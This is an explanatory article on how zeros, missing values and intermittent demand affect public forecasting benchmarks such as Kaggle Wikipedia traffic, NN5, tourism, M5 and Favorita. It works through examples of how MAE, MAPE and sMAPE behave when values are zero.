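# Zero-valued and intermittent series in public forecasting benchmarks

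## Forecasting benchmarks, zeros and the need to scale errors

A time series is a sequence of values measured at regular intervals, such as the daily views of a Wikipedia page or the cash withdrawn from one machine each day. Time-series forecasting means predicting later values from earlier ones. Shops forecast sales to decide what to order, and banks forecast withdrawals to decide how much cash to load. Forecasting methods range from repeating the last value to neural networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. Researchers can seldom tell from theory which method will do best on real data, so they run the methods on shared public collections of series, called benchmarks, and compare the errors.

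Many series in these collections contain zeros. A zero may mean that nobody opened the page or bought the product that day, or that the record is missing. Most of the usual error measures involve division, and zeros in a series can make the divisor zero or very small. The score may then be undefined or enormous, or it may favour a useless forecast.

### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark combines a set of series with a rule for scoring forecasts of them. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2019) describes the task for a single series. A method receives the values observed so far, called the history, and must forecast the next H values at once, where H is called the horizon. The organisers hold back the actual values, compute each method's error on them, average the errors over all steps and all series, and rank the methods by the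 result.

A method that forecasts all 56 days at once cannot use the observed value from day 1 to forecast day 2. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) describes two basic ways to handle this. A recursive method forecasts one day, then treats that forecast as an observation when forecasting the next, so early errors carry through to the end. A direct method trains a separate model for each of the 56 days, which prevents errors from building up but ignores how the days depend on one another.

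The M5 competition of 2020 shows how organisers guard the held-back values. It belongs to a series of contests that the forecaster Spyros Makridakis began in the early 1980s, and it asked for forecasts of daily unit sales at Walmart. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that teams first received 1,913 days of data and could submit forecasts for the next 28 days up to five times a day, with their scores shown on a public leaderboard. Repeated feedback lets a team tune its method to the hidden answers, so on 1 June the organisers released those 28 days and asked for forecasts of the following 28, without a leaderboard. The Wikipedia competition, which the data-science platform Kaggle ran in 2017, had a stricter safeguard because its final test days had not yet happened when the teams submitted.

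*The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) reviewed seventeen competitions and found that all but three scored forecasts over one window with a fixed starting point and concealed test data. It counts this as a weakness of M5, because one window may not represent the whole series. The problem is worse where zeros are common. If a product sells about once a month, a 28-day window may contain one sale or none, and the ranking of methods on that product depends on which. GIFT-Eval and BOOM, two newer benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models (large networks trained on many series and applied to new ones without further training), move the starting point forward and score several windows, but an audit in *When, Not How Much* (2026) found windows in both that are almost entirely zeros.

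Benchmarks usually include a few very simple forecasts because a score means little without a comparison. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value for every future step. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, such as last Tuesday's withdrawals for next Tuesday or last July's visitors for next July. In *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) used these two forecasts to check whether the winning Kaggle entries were accurate enough to justify their complexity. They chose them partly because both still work when data are missing. Kaggle's own baseline for the Wikipedia competition was even simpler and forecast zero for every page on every day.

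### The main datasets

Most examples in the debate about zeros come from four collections. Two are Kaggle competitions already mentioned, Wikipedia web traffic and M5. The third is NN5, a 2008 competition on cash withdrawals at British ATMs, and the fourth is a set of tourism figures from tourism bodies and earlier academic studies. *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2021) put the Wikipedia, NN5 and tourism data in one public archive, which has made them easy to reuse.

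| Dataset | Series | Frequency | History | Horizon | Original measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia web traffic (2017) | 145,063 | Daily | 803 days | 62 days, after a 2-day gap | sMAPE |
| NN5 (2008) | 111 | Daily | 735 days | 56 days | sMAPE |
| Tourism, monthly | 366 | Monthly | 67 to 309 months | 24 months | MASE |
| Tourism, quarterly | 427 | Quarterly | 22 to 122 quarters | 8 quarters | MASE |
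| Tourism, yearly | 518 | Yearly | 7 to 43 years | 4 years | MASE |
| M5 retail sales (2020) | 30,490 | Daily | 96 to 1,941 days | 28 days | Weighted RMSSE |

In the last column, sMAPE stands for symmetric mean absolute percentage error, MASE for mean absolute scaled error, and RMSSE for root mean squared scaled error.

Some of these details differ between publications. M5 is often listed with 42,840 series instead of 30,490. The smaller number covers individual products in individual stores (3,049 products in 10 stores), and the larger one also includes totals for departments, states and other groupings. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2011) describe MASE in *The tourism forecasting competition* as an alternative measure they considered, while the survey by Makridakis and colleagues lists it as the competition's measure of point-forecast accuracy.

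Sources disagree most about the Wikipedia horizon. *TSPP* (2023), a paper on a benchmarking tool, gives 62 scored days, starting after a two-day gap from the end of the available history. This fits the competition dates, since the data ran to 10 September 2017, forecasts were due on 12 September, and the test period ended on 13 November. Godahewa and colleagues give 59 days, the length of an earlier window (1 January to 28 February 2017) that Hewamalage and colleagues used for an experiment on only 997 of the pages. The original task description, which *DSGym* (2026) reprints as an exercise for AI data-science agents, extends this first-stage window to 1 March. Bojer and Meldgaard list a horizon of 12 to 42 days, which matches neither stage. Two papers that report a score "on the Wikipedia data" may therefore have used different days, and even different pages.

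### Why raw errors cannot be averaged

None of the four competitions ranked methods by raw error. The simplest raw measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between the forecast and the actual value over all periods. It works well for a single series because it has the same units as the series and doesn't require dividing by anything that could be zero.

Unscaled errors become a problem when they are averaged over more than one series. Suppose one Wikipedia page gets 50,000 views a day and another gets 10. Method 1 misses the popular page by 2,400 views a day and the obscure one by 20, while method 2 misses them by 2,500 and 1. Averaged over the two pages, the MAE is 1,210 for method 1 and 1,250.5 for method 2, so method 1 ranks first. Yet the two methods are almost equally good on the popular page, with errors of 4.8% and 5% of the traffic, and method 1 is far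 worse on the obscure page, with an error of 200% against 10% for method 2. In a collection of 145,063 pages, the most popular ones can determine the average almost regardless of how a method performs on the rest.

This is sometimes appropriate. Somebody who pays for server capacity cares about total views, so a popular page should count for more. Makridakis and colleagues accept such weights where some series matter more than others, for example because the products are expensive or perishable. But the weights should depend on the purpose of the forecast, and in a raw average they depend on which numbers happen to be large. Where units differ, the average is meaningless. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that the tourism collection is just "tourism related", with no details of what each series measures. If the compiler of one series had recorded visitors in thousands instead of individually,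 the error for that series would shrink by a factor of 1,000 and the ranking of methods could change, although every forecast would be as good as before.

The remedy is to divide each error by something that grows and shrinks with the series. Ben Taieb and colleagues give this as the reason why they can average sMAPE over all 111 cash machines: it is a relative measure, so the size of a machine's withdrawals drops out. There are three common choices of divisor:

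- A percentage error divides each miss by the actual value in that period or, in the symmetric version, by the average of the actual value and the forecast.
- A relative error divides each miss by the miss of a simple forecast, such as the naive one, for the same period.
- A scaled error divides a method's average miss in the test period by the average miss of the naive or seasonal naive forecast within the history.

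Any of these divisors can be 0, though not equally often. On a day without views, the actual value is 0. If the last value in the history was also 0, the naive forecast's miss for that day is 0 too. The average miss within the history is 0 only if the naive forecast was right throughout, for instance because the page had no visitors at all. Relative and scaled measures are now generally preferred to percentage ones, according to Makridakis and colleagues, but percentage errors still dominate in practice because people find them more intuitive.

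### Occasional zeros and intermittent series

The problems zeros cause depend on how many there are and how they are spread over time. In an intermittent series, many periods are zero and positive values occur irregularly. Daily sales of a spare part that sells three times a month are intermittent, since most of the values are zero. A cash machine that breaks down twice a year also has zeros in its daily withdrawals, but the series is not intermittent because nearly all other days have ordinary withdrawals.

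Forecasters usually describe an intermittent series with two numbers. One is the average interval between non-zero values, which equals 1 when there are no zeros and rises as zeros become more common. The other is the squared coefficient of variation of the non-zero values, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. It is small when those values are all about the same size.

Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, used these two numbers to sort series into four classes, with cut-offs of 1.32 periods for the interval and 0.49 for the squared coefficient of variation. They derived the cut-offs by comparing the expected squared error of three forecasting methods on different kinds of series, rather than by looking for natural groups in the data. The methods were an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent periods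 the most weight; Croston's method, which estimates the size of the positive values and the interval between them separately and then divides size by interval; and a modified version of Croston's method. They then tested the resulting rules on 3,000 series from the automotive industry.

| | Squared coefficient of variation below 0.49 | Squared coefficient of variation above 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval below 1.32 | Smooth | Erratic |
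| Average interval above 1.32 | Intermittent | Lumpy |

An interval of 1.32 means that about 76% of periods have a positive value and 24% are zero. Some practitioners instead use a round share of zeros, such as 10% or 20%, as the cutoff. Many writers also use "intermittent" more broadly than the table does, for any series with many scattered zeros, including lumpy series.

By these cut-offs, the typical NN5 series is far from intermittent. Ben Taieb and colleagues found that zeros and missing values together make up about 2.5% of the data, which corresponds to an average interval of roughly 1.03. A shop that closes every Sunday has zeros on one day in seven, but its average interval is still only 7/6, or about 1.17. Those zeros fall on the same day each week, so the seasonal naive forecast gets them all right.

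Published figures do not always distinguish intermittent series from those that merely contain some zeros. Bojer and Meldgaard find "some degree of intermittency" in about 26% of the Wikipedia series, and in more than 98% of the series in four other Kaggle competitions. One of those four covers the daily sales of whole drugstores, where a zero most likely means the store was closed. A figure that high suggests a test much looser than an interval of 1.32, perhaps the presence of any zero. The 26% for Wikipedia is therefore better read as the share of pages with some zeros than as the share that Syntetos and his co-authors would call intermittent.

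The M4 competition of 2018 excluded intermittent series from its 100,000 series. M5 was the first M competition to include them, because they are typical of sales of a single product in a single store. It therefore could not simply reuse error measures that had caused little trouble on the earlier collections.

### A small example

A series of ten days is enough to show how the measures behave. Suppose a shop sells the following numbers of a product on ten successive days:

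0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1

The sales fall on days 3, 7 and 10, so the gaps between them are 4 and 3 days and the average interval is 3.5. A common shortcut, dividing ten days by three sales, gives 3.3. The sizes 3, 2 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2/3, which gives a squared coefficient of variation of about 0.17. With only three sales to go on, the series looks intermittent rather than lumpy. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) generated artificial series with nearly the same profile, an interval of 3.3 and a squared coefficient of variation of 0.16, to test Google's pretrained forecasting model TimesFM-3 on intermittent demand.

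The forecast horizon is four days, on which the shop sells 0, 2, 0 and 0 units. Forecast A is 0 every day. Forecast B is 0.6 every day, the historical mean (six units sold in ten days). The naive forecast would be 1 every day, the last observed value.

| | Day 11 | Day 12 | Day 13 | Day 14 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Miss of forecast A (always 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
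| Miss of forecast B (always 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Forecast A is exactly right on three days and wrong by 2 on the other. Forecast B is closer on the one day with a sale, but its small errors on the other three add up to more than that improvement. A therefore has the lower MAE, although a shop that ordered by forecast A would never stock the product.

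## Where the zeros in these datasets come from

In the shop example, every zero was a day on which the shop was open and nobody bought the product. In a public dataset, a 0 can also mean that the shop was closed, that the product was out of stock or not yet on sale, or that the record was missing and whoever prepared the file filled the gap with 0. A forecasting method and the formula that scores it receive the same 0 in every case, but these zeros should not count equally. A good method can learn that a product sells about twice a week, but not when a server will fail to count visitors. A forecast of 400 views for a day when the server failed is not wrong just because the file shows 0.

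### Wikipedia page views

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes daily page view counts online. According to the help page of Wikimedia's chart tool, these counts go back only to July 2015, so the competition's series start on 1 July 2015. Many daily values in the competition data are blank. A blank may mean that nobody opened the page that day or that no count exists, and the file does not distinguish between the two.

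Hewamalage and colleagues found many more missing values here than in NN5. Because they could not tell these values from real zeros, they set them all to 0. Bojer and Meldgaard did the same when they compared the Kaggle datasets, and note that the top-scoring contestants had too.

The Monash archive has two versions of the data. Where the original has no number, one version has a question mark and the other, *Kaggle Wikipedia Web Traffic Daily Dataset (without Missing Values)* (2020), has a 0. Godahewa and colleagues justify the zeros on the grounds that the dataset is intermittent, which is partly circular because the filled-in zeros are one reason it looks intermittent. The question marks avoid that problem but don't show why a value is missing. The archive later extended the data to 30 June 2022 with counts from Wikimedia's service for the same 145,063 pages, again in two versions: *Extended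 Wikipedia Web Traffic Daily Dataset (with Missing Values)* and *Extended Wikipedia Web Traffic Daily Dataset (without Missing Values)*.

Many of the blanks are probably real zeros. On the foundation's public issue tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator (2016), developers discussed what a chart tool should show when the service returns "no data found". They reasoned that if the page exists and is not new, it has probably had no recorded views, so the tool can safely show zeros. They were writing about pages with no data at all, but the same reasoning seems to apply to single days on which an obscure page has no entry.

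Other blanks are plainly not zeros. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pageviews API returning 404 for 2026-04-17 onward* (2026), a user reports that the service has no data for English Wikipedia from 17 April 2026, and another adds that it has not worked for three days. This outage came long after the competition, but anyone who downloads a fresh copy of the series and fills the gaps with 0 will wrongly record at least three days with no readers. There is a similar, smaller gap at the end of every download, because the service takes about 24 hours, and sometimes longer, to load a new day. Wikimedia's chart tool leaves such days blank rather than showing them as zero.

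Comparing each blank with other pages and neighboring days would separate many of these cases. The service probably failed if thousands of pages have a blank on the same day, whereas a blank on one obscure page between days with one or two views probably means that nobody came. Neither version in the archive makes this distinction.

Summing daily values into weekly totals can hide zeros that stand for missing data. For the *Kaggle Wikipedia Web Traffic Weekly Dataset* (2020), the compilers replaced missing values with zeros before summing the days of each week. If a page gets 70 views a day and two days are missing, its weekly total falls from 490 to 350. Because the total is not 0, a search for suspicious zeros will not find it, and a forecasting method will treat the drop as a real dip in interest.

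### How many Wikipedia zeros are missing values

Bojer and Meldgaard found some intermittency in 26% of the Wikipedia series, but their count includes missing values filled in as zeros. Before counting, they set missing and negative values to 0, dropped series that were entirely zero, and removed the zeros at the start of each remaining series. Removing the leading zeros keeps pages that did not yet exist in July 2015 from looking like pages that nobody read for months, but blanks in the middle of a series still count as zeros.

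In a September 2026 audit, Schoess and von Wangenheim measured how much of the sparseness comes from missing records. To get sparse series for *When, Not How Much*, they took the version of the extended Wikipedia data that fills gaps with zeros and kept every page with at least two days with views and at least 40% zeros. Only 7,048 of the 145,063 pages (4.9%) qualified. They then looked up the same days in the version that marks the gaps. Missing values made up 55% of all days in the sparse set and 79% of its zeros.

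If the missing 55% of days account for 79% of the zeros, zeros make up about 70% of all days. Of every 100 days in the sparse set, about 30 have views, 15 have a recorded count of 0, and 55 have no record. If a missing record means no visitors, the average interval between days with views is about 3.3 days. Counting only recorded days, it is about 1.5, because 30 of those 45 days have views. Both intervals are above the cut-off of 1.32, but they imply very different patterns of visits, and the data alone do not show which is closer to the truth.

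Some pages may have passed the sparsity filter even though they had steady traffic for as long as they existed. For example, if Wikipedia's editors deleted a page with 500 daily views at the end of 2018, the file would show no views for the remaining three and a half of the seven years, which is enough to meet the 40% threshold.

Values are also missing from the days used to test methods. Schoess and von Wangenheim scored 64-day windows that contained both zeros and views. In those windows, 45% of the days and 68% of the zeros had no record, and 91% of the windows had at least one missing day. They therefore describe their Wikipedia results as results about recorded activity. On windows without missing days, the lead of a directly trained model over models built on pretrained networks shrank by about two thirds.

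GIFT-Eval Pretrain, a collection of training data for pretrained forecasting models, contains the same 145,063 pages over the same dates but stores missing values differently. A model may therefore have been trained on one treatment of the gaps and tested on another.

### Retail sales in M5 and Favorita

The same audit covered M5 and the Favorita data, a Kaggle dataset of daily sales of individual products in an Ecuadorian grocery chain's stores. In the table, "all windows" means every 64-day window of the series sampled for testing. "Scored windows" are those that contain both zeros and positive values and follow a year with at least two active days.

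| Dataset | Series in the source | Series with at least 40% zeros and two active days | Zeros in all windows | Zeros in scored windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, extended | 145,063 | 7,048 (4.9%) | 70.1% | 65.6% |
| M5 | 30,490 | 26,334 (86.4%) | 72.0% | 64.1% |
| Favorita | 174,685 | 121,619 (69.6%) | 67.9% | 45.7% |

The zero shares in the last two columns are similar across the datasets partly because of the filter. The middle column is a better guide to the collections themselves, and it shows that zeros dominate most M5 and Favorita series but only one in twenty Wikipedia pages.

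Most M5 zeros probably reflect ordinary days without a sale, since a single store often goes a day without selling a particular product. But the audit counted zeros over the dataset's full calendar of 1,941 days, including the days before a product's first sale. The shortest M5 series has 96 days, so the 1,845 days before that product's first sale count as zeros. Its series would be 95% zeros even if the product sold every day afterwards. The 86.4% figure therefore overstates the share of products with irregular demand, although the audit does not show by how much.

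The Favorita source file has no rows for days without sales, so building a regular daily series requires adding those rows and filling them with 0. This is mostly correct, because a missing row does mean that the store sold none of the product. But the file has no information on stock, so a day when the product was sold out looks the same as a day when nobody wanted it. The difference matters to a store that orders by the forecast, because zeros from empty shelves lower the forecast and lead the store to order less.

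Schoess and von Wangenheim created a few more zeros when they prepared the data. They rounded fractional sales down to whole units, so a sale of 0.7 kilograms of one of the items Favorita sells by weight became 0. Only 0.4% of the source records were below one unit. Returns, which the file shows as negative sales, also became zeros.

The largest group of doubtful zeros in Favorita comes from products that were probably not on sale. Of the 608,100 test windows in the audit, 232,239 (38%) followed a year in which the product had sold on fewer than two days. In M5, the share was 18%. A few of these products may have sold very slowly, but most had presumably not reached the store yet or were no longer sold there. Removing these windows, along with those with no sales or no zeros, lowered Favorita's share of zeros from 67.9% to 45.7%.

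Similar steps lie behind the figure of more than 98% that Bojer and Meldgaard report for Favorita and three other Kaggle competitions. In one of these, the drugstore chain Rossmann left out the days on which a store was closed, so a week had seven days for stores that opened on Sundays and six for those that did not. Bojer and Meldgaard added the missing Sundays with sales of 0 to make the weeks equally long. This was sensible, but it means that a busy store that closes every Sunday also counts towards the 98%. In another competition, on Walmart sales around storms, 4,740 of the original 4,995 series (95%) were zero on every day. Bojer and Meldgaard removed these series, for which any forecast other than 0 would have been wrong, and kept the remaining 255.

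### Cash withdrawals in NN5

Unlike the Wikipedia file, NN5 distinguishes zeros from missing values. A 0 means that nobody withdrew money that day, and a missing value means that no amount is on record. Ben Taieb and colleagues treat both as gaps and give only a combined share of 2.5%, which is about 18 days per cash machine over the two years.

The zeros probably come from days when a cash machine broke down, ran out of banknotes or was in a closed building, or possibly from days when a failed data connection left no record. If people otherwise use a machine every day, a 0 is weak evidence that nobody wanted cash. A bank that treated such zeros as a lack of demand would load less money into a machine because it had once run out.

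Published studies fill these gaps in different ways. Hewamalage and colleagues replace each missing value with the series' median for that weekday. They prefer this to the median of all days because withdrawals follow a strong weekly pattern. Godahewa and colleagues adopted the method for the archive's version without gaps. The method does not change recorded zeros.

Ben Taieb and colleagues instead take the median of the available values a week and a year away from the gap, and they replace the zeros too. With 735 days of data, nearly every day has only one neighbour 365 days away. That neighbour falls on a different weekday, because 365 days are 52 weeks and one day. A missing Saturday is therefore typically filled from two Saturdays and either a Friday or a Sunday. The median limits the effect of this mismatch, since the Friday or Sunday value is chosen only if it lies between the two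 Saturday values. An advantage of the method is that it uses values close in time to the gap or from the same season, whereas a median over two years ignores any growth in a machine's use.

As a result, two papers that report results on NN5 may have trained their methods on different histories, one with occasional days of no withdrawals and one without any. Each series in the archive's version has 791 days, 735 of history and 56 of test data, so a weekday median over the whole series includes about eight values from the test period. Those eight hardly change a median of 113 values, but filling gaps in the history with it still uses information from the future. Gaps in the test period are also filled in with values that were never observed, and forecasts are then scored against them.

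### Tourism

Zeros are least worrying in the tourism data, though little is documented about them. Hewamalage and colleagues write that the NN5, Wikipedia and tourism series are non-negative, "meaning that they also have 0 values", but a non-negative series need not contain zeros, and visitor numbers may never come near 0. The paper does not count the zeros either, because its authors were choosing a transformation and only needed to know that zeros could occur. They took logarithms of the data and, since the logarithm of 0 is undefined, first added 1 to every value in any series that contained a 0.

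Godahewa and colleagues list no missing values in the tourism data, so the archive has not turned any gaps into zeros. The values are totals over months, quarters or years, and totals over such long periods are seldom 0. If a small attraction had a 50% chance of no visitors each day, independent of other days, the chance of a 30-day month without any visitors would be about one in a billion. A 0 in a monthly series would more likely reflect a seasonal closure, or rounding by an office that reports visitors in thousands.

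Godahewa and colleagues' analysis of the archive's datasets supports this, at least for the yearly series. They computed several features of each series, including the strength of its trend and its entropy, which is high when a series is hard to predict from its past. The yearly tourism series resembled those of the early M competitions, with strong trends and neighbouring values close together. Wikipedia traffic and a collection of monthly car-part sales had high entropy, which they attribute mainly to intermittent series. The monthly set could still contain a few zeros, so anyone using these series should count them first.

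### How filling a gap changes the history and the error

Seven datasets in the archive had missing values, which the compilers filled in three main ways. They used the weekday median for NN5, and mostly carried the last observed value forward for household electricity use, air quality and sunspots. They filled the gaps in the Wikipedia, car-part and wind-farm data with zeros. Some gaps in the wind-farm data last more than seven days, so a week of missing readings can appear as a week of zero output.

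As an example, the table shows daily withdrawals, in thousands of pounds, from a cash machine whose data have two gaps. The first three weeks are the history and the fourth is the test period. A dash marks a missing record.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Week 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Week 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | – | 22 | 11 |
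| Week 4 (test) | 12 | – | 12 | 12 | 23 | 24 | 12 |

The seasonal naive forecast for week 4 repeats week 3, so its Friday value depends on how the missing Friday in week 3 is handled. Filling the gap with 0 gives a forecast of 0, and filling it with the weekday median gives 22, halfway between the two earlier Fridays. If the gap stays blank, the forecast can use the last recorded Friday, which is 24. For the missing Tuesday in the test week, the forecast is 11 in all three cases, but it is compared with 0, the historical Tuesday median of 11, or nothing, depending on the method.

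| Treatment of both gaps | Miss on Tuesday | Miss on Friday | MAE in week 4 | Average miss within the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with 0 | 11 | 23 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Fill with the weekday median | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Leave blank and do not score | – | 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Filling the gaps with zeros gives an MAE more than five times as high as filling them with medians, for the same machine and forecasting method. Using the median makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it is, because it adds a Tuesday with no error. The error is zero because both the forecast and the invented "actual" value come from the same history. Leaving Tuesday out avoids this and averages the error over the six days with records.

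The last column shows the seasonal naive forecast's average error within the history, where week 1 served as the forecast for week 2 and week 2 for week 3. A scaled error is the test error divided by this number. The false zero nearly doubles the divisor, which makes the series look harder to forecast than it is. The scaled error is 1.63 with zeros, 0.52 with medians and 0.61 with blanks, so scaling removes only part of the distortion. If the only gap had been in the history, and a better method had still forecast Friday correctly, the inflated divisor would have made that method's error look too small.

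For an obscure Wikipedia page, the opposite advice can apply. Suppose a page has 2, 1 and 3 views on three of ten days, and the other seven days are blank because nobody visited. Filling the blanks with 0 gives the correct average of 0.6 views a day. Ignoring them, or filling them with the median of the recorded days, gives an average of 2.

Omitting days also distorts the scoring. If the next ten days follow the same pattern, a constant forecast of 2 has an MAE of 1.6 over all ten days, and a forecast of 0 has an MAE of 0.6. If only the three recorded days count, the MAE is 0.67 for the forecast of 2 and 2 for the forecast of 0, which reverses the ranking. Anyone who used the Favorita file without restoring the omitted days would make this mistake on a large scale.

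Filling a gap with zero is better where the source drops inactive periods, and using a typical value or leaving the gap blank is better where the recording failed. The Wikipedia data has gaps of both kinds, so a study that uses it should ideally report results with and without the missing days.

### Which of the datasets are intermittent

M5 and Favorita are the only datasets discussed here in which most series are intermittent in the broad sense. Even in the audit's scored windows, which leave out long stretches without sales, 64.1% of M5 days and 45.7% of Favorita days are zero. These shares correspond to average intervals between sales of about 2.8 and 1.8 days, well above the 1.32 cutoff. The shares cover only the series that passed the filter, which are most of each collection. The audit does not report how much the positive sales vary in size, so its figures cannot separate intermittent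 products from lumpy ones.

The Wikipedia collection as a whole does not qualify, although Godahewa and colleagues call it intermittent. At most about a quarter of its pages have any zeros after their first views, by Bojer and Meldgaard's count, and 4.9% of pages have at least 40% zeros. The share of pages above the cut-off of 24% zeros is presumably between these figures. Both counts treat missing records as zeros, so the true share is lower to the extent that pages were visited when records are missing.

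NN5 only contains some zeros, and tourism in all likelihood very few.

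## Percentage errors when the actual value is zero

NN5 and the tourism data contain few zeros, but one is enough to leave a whole series without a percentage-error score, because each period's error is divided by that period's actual value. Researchers and software developers avoid this by leaving out the periods with zeros or changing the divisor. Either choice can change which forecast ranks first.

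### MAPE

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) expresses each miss as a percentage of the actual value and averages the percentages. With y for the actual value, f for the forecast and n for the number of periods:

MAPE = (1/n) × the sum of 100 × |y − f| / |y|

If a shop sells 50 units and the forecast was 40, the percentage error is 20%. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) explain in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, a survey of error measures, that forecasters devised percentage errors for high-volume stock-keeping series with no intermittency. In such series, the divisor, which is the actual value, is never near 0.

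The shop in the earlier example sold 0, 2, 0 and 0 units over the four forecast days. On day 12, the only day with a sale, forecast A (always 0) is off by 100% and forecast B (always 0.6) by 70%. On the other three days, A's percentage error is 0/0, which is undefined, and B's is 0.6/0, which most software reports as infinite, so neither forecast has a usable MAPE.

Some software skips the periods in which the actual value is 0, and a user who sees only the final percentage will not notice. In the example this leaves one day, on which B has an error of 70% and A has an error of 100%. But a forecast of 2 units every day would then have a MAPE of 0%, although a shop that followed it would order eight units and sell two, because the score does not penalise forecasts that are too high on days without sales. As Hewamalage and colleagues point out, skipping those days amounts to deciding that accuracy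 on them does not matter, which may or may not be true of the application.

Unlike the mean, the median percentage error stays finite when only a few actual values are zero. Here, three of B's four errors are infinite, so the median is too.

Values close to 0 cause a related problem, because the MAPE is then defined but depends almost entirely on those values. Suppose a Wikipedia page has 1,000 views on nine days and 1 view on the tenth, when the counting service was down for most of the day. A forecast of 950 every day misses by 5% on the nine normal days and by 94,900% on the tenth, for a MAPE of about 9,495%. Halving the error on all the normal days would lower the MAPE by about two percentage points.

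MAPE also favours low forecasts. If the actual value is positive, a forecast between 0 and that value has an error of at most 100%, but the error of a high forecast has no upper limit. For a page that alternates between 1 and 9 views, a forecast of 5, the mean, has errors of 400% and 44%, so its MAPE is 222%. A forecast of 0 has a MAPE of 100%, and a forecast of 1 has a MAPE of 44%. Forecasting no views therefore scores better than forecasting the correct average, even though this series contains no zeros.

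### Symmetric MAPE

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) limits the damage from small actual values by including the forecast in the divisor:

sMAPE = (1/n) × the sum of 200 × |y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

The sMAPE expresses each miss as a percentage of the average of the absolute values of the actual and the forecast. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Makridakis, and many early competitions used it. Each result lies between 0 and 200 because the miss can't exceed the sum of the two absolute values. For the page with the faulty tenth day, the error on that day is 199.6, and the sMAPE over all ten days is about 25, compared with a MAPE of 9,495.

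sMAPE is symmetric only in that swapping the forecast and the actual value leaves the error unchanged. Misses of the same size above and below the actual value score differently. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 66.7 and a forecast of 150 scores 40. So, at least while values stay well above 0, sMAPE slightly favours high forecasts, whereas MAPE favours low ones.

When the actual value is 0, the formula no longer measures how far off the forecast is. The miss and the divisor both equal |f|, so they cancel and the error is 200 for any forecast other than 0. Forecasts of 0.001 views and a million views both score 200. A missing value stored as zero therefore gives every method the maximum error unless its forecast is exactly 0. If the forecast is also 0, the formula gives 0/0, and someone has to define the result.

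The natural choice is to count 0/0 as an error of 0, since the forecast was exactly right. In the shop example, forecast A then has errors of 0, 200, 0 and 0, for an sMAPE of 50. Forecast B has an error of 200 on each of the three days without sales and 200 × 1.4 / 2.6 = 107.7 on day 12, for an sMAPE of 176.9. The other common choice is to drop the 0/0 days. Only day 12 then counts for A, so its sMAPE rises to 200. B is never 0, so all four days still count and its sMAPE stays at 176.9.

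| Treatment of a day on which actual value and forecast are both 0 | Forecast A (always 0) | Forecast B (always 0.6) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the error as 0 | 50 | 176.9 | A |
| Drop the day | 200 | 176.9 | B |
| Leave the error undefined | undefined | 176.9 | no comparison |

The ranking reverses because dropping the 0/0 days removes only perfect forecasts. A's three correct forecasts don't count, and the two methods are no longer scored on the same days. Counting 0/0 as 0 avoids this but makes the score extremely sensitive to small changes in forecasts near 0. If A forecast 0.001 instead of 0, its sMAPE would rise from 50 to nearly 200, although the difference is too small for any shop to act on.

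All three treatments exist in published software. RDocumentation's *sMAPE.ts*, the manual page for a function in the R package tspredit, specifies the mean "excluding zero denominators", which drops those days. The function in another R package, Metrics, returns "not a number" for such a day, according to the documentation on Quantargo. An ordinary average that includes that day is then undefined too, which is inconvenient but alerts the user to the problem.

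The scale also differs. Oracle's *sMAPE* divides by the sum of the actual value and the forecast without the factor of 2, so its maximum is 100 and forecast A would score 25 instead of 50. *SMAPE*, in the manual of the Python package permetrics, calls the measure "notorious" for its conflicting definitions and offers four variants. The factor of 2 is easy to spot and cannot change a ranking, but the treatment of 0/0 can change one, and readers can't tell which treatment a paper's software used if the paper prints only the formula.

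### The Kaggle Wikipedia competition

The largest public test to score forecasts by sMAPE was Kaggle's Wikipedia competition of 2017. Each contestant had to forecast 145,063 series over 62 days, or about nine million values. According to the web page *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions*, the series are split by type of traffic, such as mobile or desktop visits. Splitting an obscure page's few daily visitors produces more days with a count of 0 than its total traffic would have.

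The competition's rules set the error to 0 when the actual value and the forecast were both 0. This was the more sensible convention, but any nonzero forecast for a day without views received an error of 200, so contestants had a strong reason to forecast exact zeros for obscure pages.

*WTF*, by Almeida, is a contestant's account of the contest, written in September 2017. In the first phase, teams had data to the end of 2016 and practised on the first 60 days of 2017. They received the last of the data only a day and a half before the final deadline, which Almeida expected to hurt complex models that take long to train. At the time of writing, Almeida ranked 74th of 1,095 teams with an sMAPE of 39.72, against 34.79 for the leader, but the days that would decide the contest were still to come.

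Almeida relied mostly on medians of past views. Medians suit sMAPE because the size of a traffic spike barely affects the error. If a page that normally has 100 views gets 10,000 and the forecast was 100, the error is 196. If a page gets a single view and the forecast was 0, the error is 200, slightly more than for missing 9,900 views.

Suppose a page has 10, 10, 12, 11, 10, 200 and 12 views in a week, and the next week is the same. A constant forecast of 11, the median, has an sMAPE of 32. A forecast of 38, the mean, has an sMAPE of 115, because it is far too high on six days out of seven. The mean would still be the better forecast for estimating the week's total traffic.

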